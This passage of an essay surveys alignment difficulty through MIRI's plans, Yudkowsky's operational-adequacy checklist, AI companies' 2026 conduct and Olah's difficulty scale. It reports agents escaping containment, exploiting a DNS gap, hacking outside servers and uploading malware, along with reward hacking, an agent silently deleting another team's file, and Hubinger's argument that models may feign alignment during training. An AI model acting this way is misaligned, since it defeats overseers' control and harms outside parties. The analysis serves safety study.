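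Another reader, who thinks alignment is more tractable than most people assume, argued that building a real and stable dath ilan would be harder than aligning AI. It would mean designing incentives that reliably produce capable and cooperative people. AI developers attempt something similar when they train a model, but they have a control over training that nobody has over an economy, where other people can interfere. Institutional reform is also likely to be slow. Yudkowsky's 2014 narrator estimated that Earth was 200 years away from having an elite like the one that guides dath ilan.

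Yudkowsky and Soares would instead make the researchers smarter. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and that its priority would be an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. A footnote says they both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, but should first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer), and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. MIRI also sees a practical advantage for regulators, who may struggle to judge when AI development has become safe to resume but could tell more easily whether enhancement had worked.

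*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares alignment researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed that they were close to making gold. Yudkowsky and Soares think the researchers are similarly unable to distinguish having a solution from feeling that they have one. In ordinary science, experiments eventually expose this kind of mistake. Einstein needed much less correction, and reached general relativity by reasoning carefully from little evidence. People a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalizing, and might come to succeed whenever they expect to. Yudkowsky gave the Keepers a very similar talent, but here he offers it only as a possibility and puts no number on it.

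Enhancement would still require coordination. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a large number of enhanced researchers might still need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies, so the companies must stop first. They acknowledge that people might reasonably fear a power grab by such a group, and they propose choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. Humanity would therefore have to build at least one institution as good as dath ilan's before the enhanced researchers could help.

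One reader of MIRI's announcement doubted that the plan would work in time, thinking that uploading and serious enhancement were many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. Another warned that even the kindest person, if uploaded and raised to superintelligence, might accidentally destroy everyone over millions of years of subjective time. A partial answer on the book's website is that the researchers would only need to become clever enough to design an aligned AI, not superintelligent. In a discussion headed *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter said they would use a weak superintelligence to help with uploading if the world were well coordinated. In the actual world, they hoped only that whoever built one first would give alignment researchers time to study it before letting it improve itself.

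Yudkowsky has called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", and the book's website says it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. MIRI has put more of its public effort into the halt, which people can support whatever they think of enhancement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted terms that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the institute was still campaigning for a global halt that June and had published an article asking the US government to lead it.

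People disagree about whether a shutdown would be better than a slower build-up. A shutdown agreement would give the actual world some of the time that dath ilan has, but not its single government or trusted Keepers, so rival states would have to enforce the agreement on one another. MIRI wrote in 2024 that such policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save us, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

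## A checklist for an adequate AI project, and what AI companies have done

No company can copy dath ilan, which has a world government and has been preparing for generations. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes a single organization that might build an aligned AGI on Earth as it is. Yudkowsky wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project would need. MIRI's staff tried for years to produce a revision they were happy with, then gave up and published the original almost unedited in May 2022. Real companies also have boards, secrets and server rooms, so we can compare them with this organization point by point.

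### Six requirements and their grades

The first requirement is trustworthy command, meaning the right people have legal and practical control of the technology, including any running AGI. The second is closure, the ability to keep discoveries from spreading by default. The project also needs operational security to protect its code from spies and thieves, and its leaders and staff need a credible commitment to the common good. Alignment mindset means somebody with technical control understands AI deeply, looks for hidden ways it could fail, and can invent new safety measures. Finally, the project needs enough computing power, talent and private insight to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

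Yudkowsky grades each requirement, though he says he is inclined to divide projects simply into adequate and inadequate. Three of the grades apply to all six:

| Requirement | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who rejects the whole idea of alignment holds power | A contract gives control of the technology to the group that understands alignment, not to the board | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board would accept a plan to erase the disks if it ever tried to release the AI |
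| Closure | Staff can avoid publishing, at some personal cost | A closed group inside the project keeps its work secret with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Encryption and confidentiality agreements would stop an amateur thief | A major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
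| Common good | Leaders do not openly hope to become dictators | Leaders would release a cancer cure if they had one and could do so | Leaders aim in the long run for what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding harm first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI will not automatically obey them | Leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort, and the safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong | A technical lead who can invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited authority, and everyone expects the work to be terribly hard |
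| Resources | The project can attract more money and good researchers | It can reach an unusual goal a year before the field, if the strongest rival does not try | It has a two-year lead over everyone else |

Command, security and resources also have an "excellent" grade, which Yudkowsky mostly warns against pursuing. Military-grade security, for example, would probably have to come from a government, and he doubts that such a government would be a trustworthy commander.

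Resources are the only item on the checklist with a fifth grade, "unrealistic". It describes a single global project with vastly more computing power and talent than anyone else, no rivals, and ten or more extra years to make sure of alignment. The project is also at least adequate in every other respect and does not answer to Trump, Putin or the UN Security Council. Yudkowsky imagines that "our distant, surviving cousins" are doing it this way, in branches of history that took a wiser course centuries ago. This project closely resembles dath ilan's. He tells readers not to attempt it here, because they would create a giant project without the trustworthy command or the alignment mindset, which would make it a more dangerous competitor.

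The standards for secrecy are strict because Yudkowsky expects a period of at least a year in which a project's AGI is not yet safe enough to use for preventing other people from destroying the world. In his view, a leak of the code during that period would be fatal, because anyone who had it could strip out the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world at once. Even if only the main ideas leaked, he thinks a rival might need just a tenth of the labour to build an unaligned version. He also thinks a merged project gets the lower of the two original grades on each dimension. If a well-screened team merges with an unscreened one, for example, the combined team includes unscreened people.

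He bases his standard for the common good on a different expectation, that the first useful AGI will be far weaker than a superintelligence and will need constant supervision. Its operators could not safely let anyone else run a powerful AI, so they would have a veto over everything people did with such systems, including human enhancement. For instance, if they decided that digital people had no rights, nobody could overrule them. A developer who expects many AGIs to coexist safely has less reason to care about the ultimate values of one company's board.

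### How the projects of 2017 scored

No project passed the checklist. MIRI said in a strategy document from the same year, which its own Rob Bensinger quotes in the comments, that it knew of no project meeting all of its conditions, though it saw various ways to get there. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the obvious candidate for adequate resources. If it also kept its work within a closed group, improved its security, put trustworthy people in charge of that group and somehow acquired the right mindset, he thought it "might be possible to save the Earth". He rated OpenAI lower on several dimensions. He considered its safety research significantly better than DeepMind's but inapplicable to serious AGI.

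Yudkowsky pictures the chance of success as a logistic curve, and he placed both laboratories in its "basement" for alignment mindset. He gives no numbers, but on a standard logistic curve, moving the input from −7 to −6 raises the probability of success from 0.09 to 0.25 percent, while moving it from −1 to 0 raises it from 27 to 50 percent. A company near the bottom could therefore make real improvements and still be almost certain to fail. Greenblatt thinks risk responds strongly to effort, which puts us on a steeper part of the curve, so he and Yudkowsky could agree about what a company had done but disagree about whether it made a meaningful difference to the risk.

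Yudkowsky calls alignment mindset "the real killer", because a project that lacks it cannot easily recognize it. Executives who cannot spot dangers themselves cannot tell a researcher who has found a deep flaw from one who talks impressively about risk. He argues that no written instructions would solve this, since some of the original ideas will turn out to be wrong and somebody has to notice before the system fails. He suggests recruiting from computer security, where people already look for hidden failures. He also says that getting the right mindset into a new project essentially means trusting him or Soares, or possibly Paul Christiano, who was then the only other person he had seen attempt deep work on alignment. This makes the most important item on the list the hardest for an outsider to check, since someone who doubts Yudkowsky's judgement has no independent way to apply it.

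### Bridges and a sensor for the Sun

Yudkowsky's checklist compares AI projects with an ideal that he designed himself. In MIRI's revised *AGI Ruin*, he uses a more familiar comparison, complaining that people who say they are building AGI show substantially less caution than engineers who want a bridge to stay up. He writes that they discuss who should control the bridge and its pot of gold, but not how strong the steel must be. He gives no measurements, and in 2026 it would be wrong to claim that nobody checks anything. But the comparison has the advantage that ordinary engineers with budgets and deadlines already meet this standard of care.

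Unlike AI developers, they also know exactly what their product should do. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues worked on guidance for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and on a sensor that had to operate inside the Sun's corona. He points out that a bridge designer knows the bridge should stay up and sway no more than a certain amount under a given load and wind. Nobody can write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs companies. In 1994 no one could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist. An AI that could invent one would be valuable because it could do something nobody yet knew how to specify.

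Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who had proposed a long written specification of how an AI should behave. Byrnes rejects that document, but he thinks AGI needs the same engineering approach as the solar sensor, with a specification that covers its motives rather than its individual actions. The sensor had to work the first time it entered the corona, and its makers could run only partial tests on the ground. They relied on a deep understanding of the device and on many safe tests, whose results they compared with what that understanding predicted to catch surprises early. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to do the same for AGI.

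One reader objected that engineers could make an AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, for instance by having it succeed at certain kinds of hack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. The reader has a point, because reliable parts are useful and current AI systems do mostly narrow work. But conditions will change most when an AI first has real power, the moment Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

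The comparison with bridges therefore combines two complaints. AI developers may be less diligent than bridge engineers, which better management could correct. They also have no equivalent of the tables that give the strength of steel, and however diligent they are, they won't have one by a launch date. A careful company would at least refuse to build an AI system until it had that knowledge, but a rival might then build the system instead.

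### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is relevant to both complaints. In July, a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company slowed down because of this incident and early signs that its coming Astra model might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

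OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and put its largest training run on hold. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI promised not to charge customers for it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

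北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, describes how another model escaped containment a month later. On September 20 an agent working on an information-retrieval task tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The model's training already penalized escapes of this kind. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more alignment measures. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

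OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and reviews each model before staff use it and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

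OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care than the pauses, because it came before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, besides the deception, the model had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized, and Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

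Both pauses were responses to escapes, not precautions taken beforehand like a bridge engineer's load calculations. Much of the account comes from OpenAI, which benefits from looking careful. But the company accepted delay and a 20 percent overhead on some of its computing while its rivals kept working. OpenAI has shown that a leading developer will sometimes accept the slow, inconvenient safety work that Arbital describes, at least temporarily and after something has gone wrong.

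Anthropic's record is not entirely consistent with its statement in August that it need not slow down. The Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had got out through a misconfigured network, reached real servers and in one case uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training that it did not consider essential. Searching old records for unknown failures and reporting them is closer to the standard in the bridge comparison than waiting for a victim to complain.

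### What cheating rates show about developers

Company announcements are hard to compare. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it runs on models from many developers. One test measures reward hacking, which is cheating to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. It runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

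OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models ranked best were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Openly downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

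The small differences may mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, and a single scenario could account for most of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The large differences are real, because a model has to cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8 percent. Some products on sale at the same time behave far worse than others, and if the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, the worst scores matter more than the best ones.

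Explaining the differences is much harder. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and a third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 18.6 percent, though presumably one set of safety policies covered all three. The gap between the best and worst of them is far wider than the gap between Neon and the OpenAI model in first place, so a score is better evidence about a model than about the company that made it. Google may have taken more care with Neon, which is newer than Flash. But Google also uses the name "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models, and a weaker model may cheat because it cannot do the task honestly. A stronger model, however, can find more loopholes. Training matters too, since rewarding a model for finished work can teach it to cheat. To measure the effect of care alone, somebody would have to train the same model with and without a particular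 safeguard, but Gray Swan tests finished products.

Cheating is also difficult to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it, and plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its own capability evaluations. Unnoticed cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so developers cannot always rely on evaluation scores to judge how dangerous their models have become.

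AI agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often when many work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too, including agents from groups that rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. A company that tested its agents only one at a time would have missed this effect.

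We can't extrapolate any of these figures to a superintelligence, because in each test people knew what cheating would look like, and in Efroni's test they had planted it. The danger Hubinger describes begins when nobody can recognize the bad behaviour. A developer whose model cheats in half of its ordinary tasks is surely not ready for that danger, but OpenAI's figure of 0.8 percent does not show that OpenAI is ready either.

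### How far the companies have moved

OpenAI has moved furthest toward the 2017 list on security. Yudkowsky's adequate project keeps its AGI in a server room with no outside connection, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes a similar measure. Yudkowsky wanted the isolation to stop foreign intelligence services, whereas OpenAI needed it to contain its own model. He assumed that an adequate project would contain its AI, and most of his security advice is about people, but in 2026 the models found the security gaps themselves.

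AI companies have made partial progress on alignment mindset. An adequate project writes down every assumption that its alignment depends on and keeps checking whether each is true. A safety case, the structured argument from evidence that aviation and nuclear regulators expect, would serve much the same purpose. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such documents as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is similar to Byrnes's point that engineers cannot yet specify what an AGI should do. Yudkowsky's "improving" grade fits OpenAI better than his "adequate" one, because the company has accepted the bridge engineer's standard as a goal while continuing to build.

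The evidence about command is thinner. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The procedure is sensible, but it can't show whether those leaders and directors understand the danger, which is Yudkowsky's standard. Two pauses and a shelved model are better evidence on that question. These measures don't show what the companies would do with a superintelligence that obeyed them, so outsiders can only guess whether they would use it for the common good.

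No company appears close to having an adequate lead time. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer and eleven days in the autumn, whereas Yudkowsky's adequate project would have enough lead to fall two years behind its own schedule. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's proposal that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before going past each one. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it. If rivals did agree, nobody would need a two-year lead, so lead time, the requirement that companies find hardest to meet, would matter much less.

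### Whether a list from 2017 is the right one

The published version of the checklist opens with the Italian general Luigi Cadorna, who spent two and a half years of the First World War ordering frontal assaults on machine guns because he could not see that war had changed. Yudkowsky argues that AGI likewise needs a new approach. Nine years later, some of his own advice, particularly on secrecy, is outdated in the same way.

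Keeping a project closed makes it harder for rivals to steal from, but also harder for outsiders to check. Gray Swan can compare models because developers release them, and other companies can learn from OpenAI's escapes because OpenAI described at least some of them. Governments have also begun to require openness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The 2017 list doesn't include inspection by an outside regulator. It mentions governments mainly as thieves, bad commanders or, in one fanciful case involving Iceland, a source of shelter. A company can keep some secrets and still be inspected, since it can report an escape without publishing its code. But if nobody outside can question a project's board, the board has to be trustworthy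 already, and the checklist offers no way to find out whether it is.

Readers also disagreed about what an adequate project should build. Yudkowsky wants the least capable AGI that could carry out one limited task, his pivotal act. In the comments, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that a limited task is easier to align than an AI that works out what people value. She argues that "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is harder to specify than it sounds because "undesirable side effects" is a very complex concept, whereas what an agent wants may have a short mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that humans do not have such neat preferences, and that learning them from data gathered at safe levels of intelligence would be much harder than training an AI to accept correction. If Kosoy is right, a project could get Yudkowsky's highest rating for mindset and still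 be trying to build the wrong kind of AI.

Even a perfect organization would not necessarily know what to do. When MIRI published the list in 2022, Bensinger explained in the comments that Yudkowsky and Soares, the people most qualified by its standards to lead the technical work, felt that their own alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue. He thought a good way to find one would be for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever worked best. That requires researchers to share their findings, which is hard in a project where people learn only what they need to know.

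## The scale that runs from the steam engine to P versus NP

Yudkowsky's adequate project has never existed, so nobody knows how it would perform. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside neural networks, compared alignment with things people have actually attempted. In 2023 he posted a chart with five labels running from easy to hard: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the American programme that landed people on the Moon), P versus NP, and impossible. He drew several views of alignment's difficulty as probability distributions, and the one he labelled "Anthropic" gives some probability to both easy and hard cases.

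The idea comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing training methods are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build it. Anthropic declined to choose between them and planned research that would be useful in each. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists, so good behaviour from current models can't show which kind of scenario we are in.

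Olah's reference actor is humanity as history records it. Real engineers with ordinary vanity and budgets built steam engines and Moon rockets, so his actor is far easier to imagine than dath ilan. It still has some advantages over today's AI developers. People had two centuries to make steam engines safe, the United States government paid for Apollo, and when a boiler or a rocket blew up, other people were still alive to find out why.

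*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an expansion of Olah's chart from the same year, replaces the historical projects with techniques. At level 2, training a model on human ratings of its answers is enough. At level 6, developers also have to look inside the model for signs of deception. At level 8, experiments on dangerous systems are useless or unsafe, so researchers must understand in advance how a model will behave. The essay put 2023 practice between levels 2 and 3. This version depends less on who does the work, but it ranks the techniques without showing how much effort each would take.

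### Where Hubinger puts alignment

Evan Hubinger used Olah's chart in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He thinks alignment is at the trivial or steam-engine end if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, and he expects people to succeed in that case. But he considers it still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

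His reason is that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems that originally worried people. Models have sometimes taken on what he calls misaligned personas, acting like a character who deceives or blackmails people. In early 2024 he gave this a 10–15 percent chance of becoming catastrophic. Developers have coped because the personas were easy to catch, and the models often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning.

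More capable models may take on different characters. A weak model cannot convincingly imitate a superintelligence, so training by reward favours characters it can imitate, such as AIs from fiction. A stronger model might earn more reward by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that character were misaligned, it could be much better at hiding its misalignment than a film villain. Training might then stop helping, because an agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to behave well during training, and once it behaves well, rewards for good results no longer push its goals in any direction.

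This argument means alignment could be as hard as Apollo, but doesn't show that it is. Developers would have succeeded with the easy versions of the problem whether the hard ones need a few more years of work or a few million person-years, and Hubinger doesn't estimate how much they need. But the work he recommends looks more like a large engineering programme than a search for one missing idea, since it includes better tools for reading models' internal states and deliberately misaligned models to practise on. He hopes that AI will eventually do most of the hard research, but he expects people to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive, partly because the AI researcher has to be aligned too.

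### Counting the work in person-years

Roger Dearnaley's *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to put numbers on the labels, measured in person-years (one person working full time for a year). Dearnaley got most of his figures by asking language models for Fermi estimates, rough calculations that combine a few plausible guesses.

| Project | What he counted | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
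| Steam-engine safety | People working mainly on safety, including the development of thermodynamics | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | Mathematicians' work so far | The past 55 years | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI alignment and safety | Full-time and substantial part-time work so far, plus some theory of how models learn | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

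These figures are not reliable as historical statistics. The steam-engine total, for example, includes 10,000–20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, based on 500–1,500 inspectors working for 45 years. But even the low end, 500 inspectors, would come to 22,500 person-years, more than the top of the range. The figures are compatible only if most of the inspectors started late in the period or worked part time.

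The alignment estimate is even less certain. Dearnaley asked ChatGPT and Claude for one several times, starting from a published count of safety researchers. One of ChatGPT's answers was 12,000–26,000 and one of Claude's was 5,300–8,700, and he could find no clear reason why these ranges don't overlap. He took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, added a little for learning theory, and used about 10,000 as a middle value.

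The table also compares unlike things. The steam-engine row covers only safety work, because engines ran well for a long time while still exploding and killing people. The Apollo row covers all the work, because keeping astronauts alive is hard to separate from getting them to the Moon. Dearnaley adds that the scale needs to be roughly logarithmic to be useful at all, with each step many times larger than the one before. His Apollo figure is more than a hundred times his steam-engine figure, partly because he counts all of one project and only part of the other.

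He then asks how far each field had got after as much work as alignment has had. Steam safety had received 3,600 person-years of work by about 1870. Engineers had good safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics, but 75–88 percent of the detailed work remained. By the 1880s the total was 10,000 person-years, and the work was close to finished. Rocketry reached the same two levels in about 1945 and 1950, when its main achievement was the V-2, a German missile with a range of 200 miles. Even in 1954, after 27,000 person-years of work, most informed observers would have said that a crewed Moon landing was decades or generations away.

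Dearnaley thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at the same point and more advanced than rocketry, and he guesses that it is 10–20 percent done. His middle estimate of the work done so far is 10,000 person-years, which implies a total of 50,000–100,000, a few times more than steam safety and a small fraction of Apollo. Across his full range of estimates, the total could be as low as 18,000, about the same as for the steam engine, or as high as 270,000.

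His case for placing alignment ahead of the rocketry of 1954 is fairly weak. He admits it rests on gut feeling, and his evidence is that stock market investors are betting that companies will be able to build and control AGI. Investors can make a lot of money from systems that people can still check, so their bets are weak evidence about superintelligence.

If alignment turned out to be as large as Apollo, the world could afford it. Apollo cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, which Dearnaley put at 40 percent of OpenAI's valuation. He worries more about time, because he doesn't think the field will finish before superintelligence arrives. He wants the field to grow at more than twice its present rate and, if possible, to have extra years to work.

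### Why effort does not put the labels in order

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time. But nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so an efficient method for any of them would give an efficient method for all.

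By Dearnaley's count, mathematicians have so far put less work into P versus NP than engineers put into making steam engines safe. He estimates that solving it will take 6,000–60,000 person-years in total, based on what he calls a very arbitrary guess at how much of the work is done. That is about the same as steam safety and around a hundred times less than Apollo, although Olah places P versus NP closer to impossible than either. At the hard end, Dearnaley's figures therefore rule out a suggestion, made by a commenter on a later essay about the chart, that its axis could be crudely replaced with a number of person-hours.

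Dearnaley explains that, beyond Apollo, the axis measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which more money and people cannot speed up. Few people are qualified to work on P versus NP, and doubling their salaries would not double their number. Arbital similarly distinguishes problems that need more work from problems that need years of sequential thinking. Olah's single axis therefore combines two scales, the amount of work and the dependence on new thinking, so a problem can be harder than Apollo without requiring more work.

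Dearnaley suggests that someone who thinks alignment is as hard as P versus NP probably believes that most current safety research will not help with superintelligence, and that success requires some abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on or that nobody has thought of. He doubts both claims. Safety in most fields comes from adding precautions one at a time and fixing the gaps, and he expects AI to be more like aviation or nuclear power than like cryptography, where everything can depend on one hard discovery. But he can't rule out a missing theory. Engineers could not have done a good job on steam engine safety without most of thermodynamics, and nobody knew at the start that they would need it.

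He also questions the assumption that people could only control a superintelligence with methods too clever for it to understand, citing himself as evidence. He knows why evolution gave him strong feelings for his family and suspects he could have weakened them if he had really wanted to, but he decided to keep them. If a superintelligence felt the same way about the motives its makers gave it, understanding them would not make it rebel. But he says he cares only weakly about evolutionary fitness itself. He has considered becoming a sperm donor, which would spread his genes, but has never done it. If evolution is the developer in this comparison, it produced a mind that is content with its motives and largely indifferent to their purpose, which is one of the outcomes alignment researchers fear.

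### When a label moves

Three of Olah's five labels refer to particular projects, and using P versus NP as a label assumes that the problem will stay unsolved. That assumption seemed safe in 2023. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it attempted, and Fortnow thought none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

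Later that month OpenAI refuted the closely related Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. The puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that nobody could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

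Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method, for a puzzle with m conditions, as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

where O stands for constant factors. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero. Whatever value of c anyone picks, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute it. Anthropic released its own refutation, and other researchers soon posted simpler ones.

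None of this settles P versus NP. The new method still takes far longer than any fixed power of n, so it does not show that 3-SAT has an efficient solution. The hypothesis would have implied that P and NP are different, so its failure removes one way of proving that they are. The method is also useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

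The refutation is still awkward for the hard end of Olah's chart. Researchers had derived many results about what computers cannot do from the assumption that no such method existed, but one did. A project that looks impossible may only be one that nobody has found a way to do, and that can change suddenly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. If Olah had chosen that as his label for a very hard problem in 2023, which would have seemed just as sensible, he would have had to replace it after three years, even though the proof would not have made alignment any easier.

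Fortnow still doesn't expect AI to solve P versus NP soon, as he told readers in December. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and within five years it was finding the proofs itself.

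How hard a label such as "P versus NP" implies a problem is therefore depends on who is working on it. For half a century that was human mathematicians, who put in a few thousand person-years, and who get discouraged and have careers to think about. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps keep it unsolved. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says that some famous conjectures needed only existing theory and "a lot of patience and belief", and that people might have proved them decades ago. Bloom thinks such problems are probably a small proportion of those still open, and nobody knows in advance which they are.

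The order of difficulty could reverse if an AI did the work. An AI that can prove theorems still needs factories, launch pads and people to reach the Moon, so for today's systems a century-old conjecture may be easier than Apollo. AI may not help alignment as much as it has helped mathematics, because a computer can check every line of a formal proof, whatever wrote it, but nobody has a comparable check for a superintelligence's behaviour. An AI could therefore do a million person-years of alignment research without people being able to tell whether it had worked. Dearnaley thinks AI might supply that much labour within a few years, but he would leave the planning and repeated checking to people, and these might then take most of the time.

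### Rushing a problem that is easy

Hubinger expects people to succeed in a steam-engine world, though he says failure would still be possible and particularly embarrassing. Michael Dickens disagreed in January 2026, arguing in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that "we likely still die".

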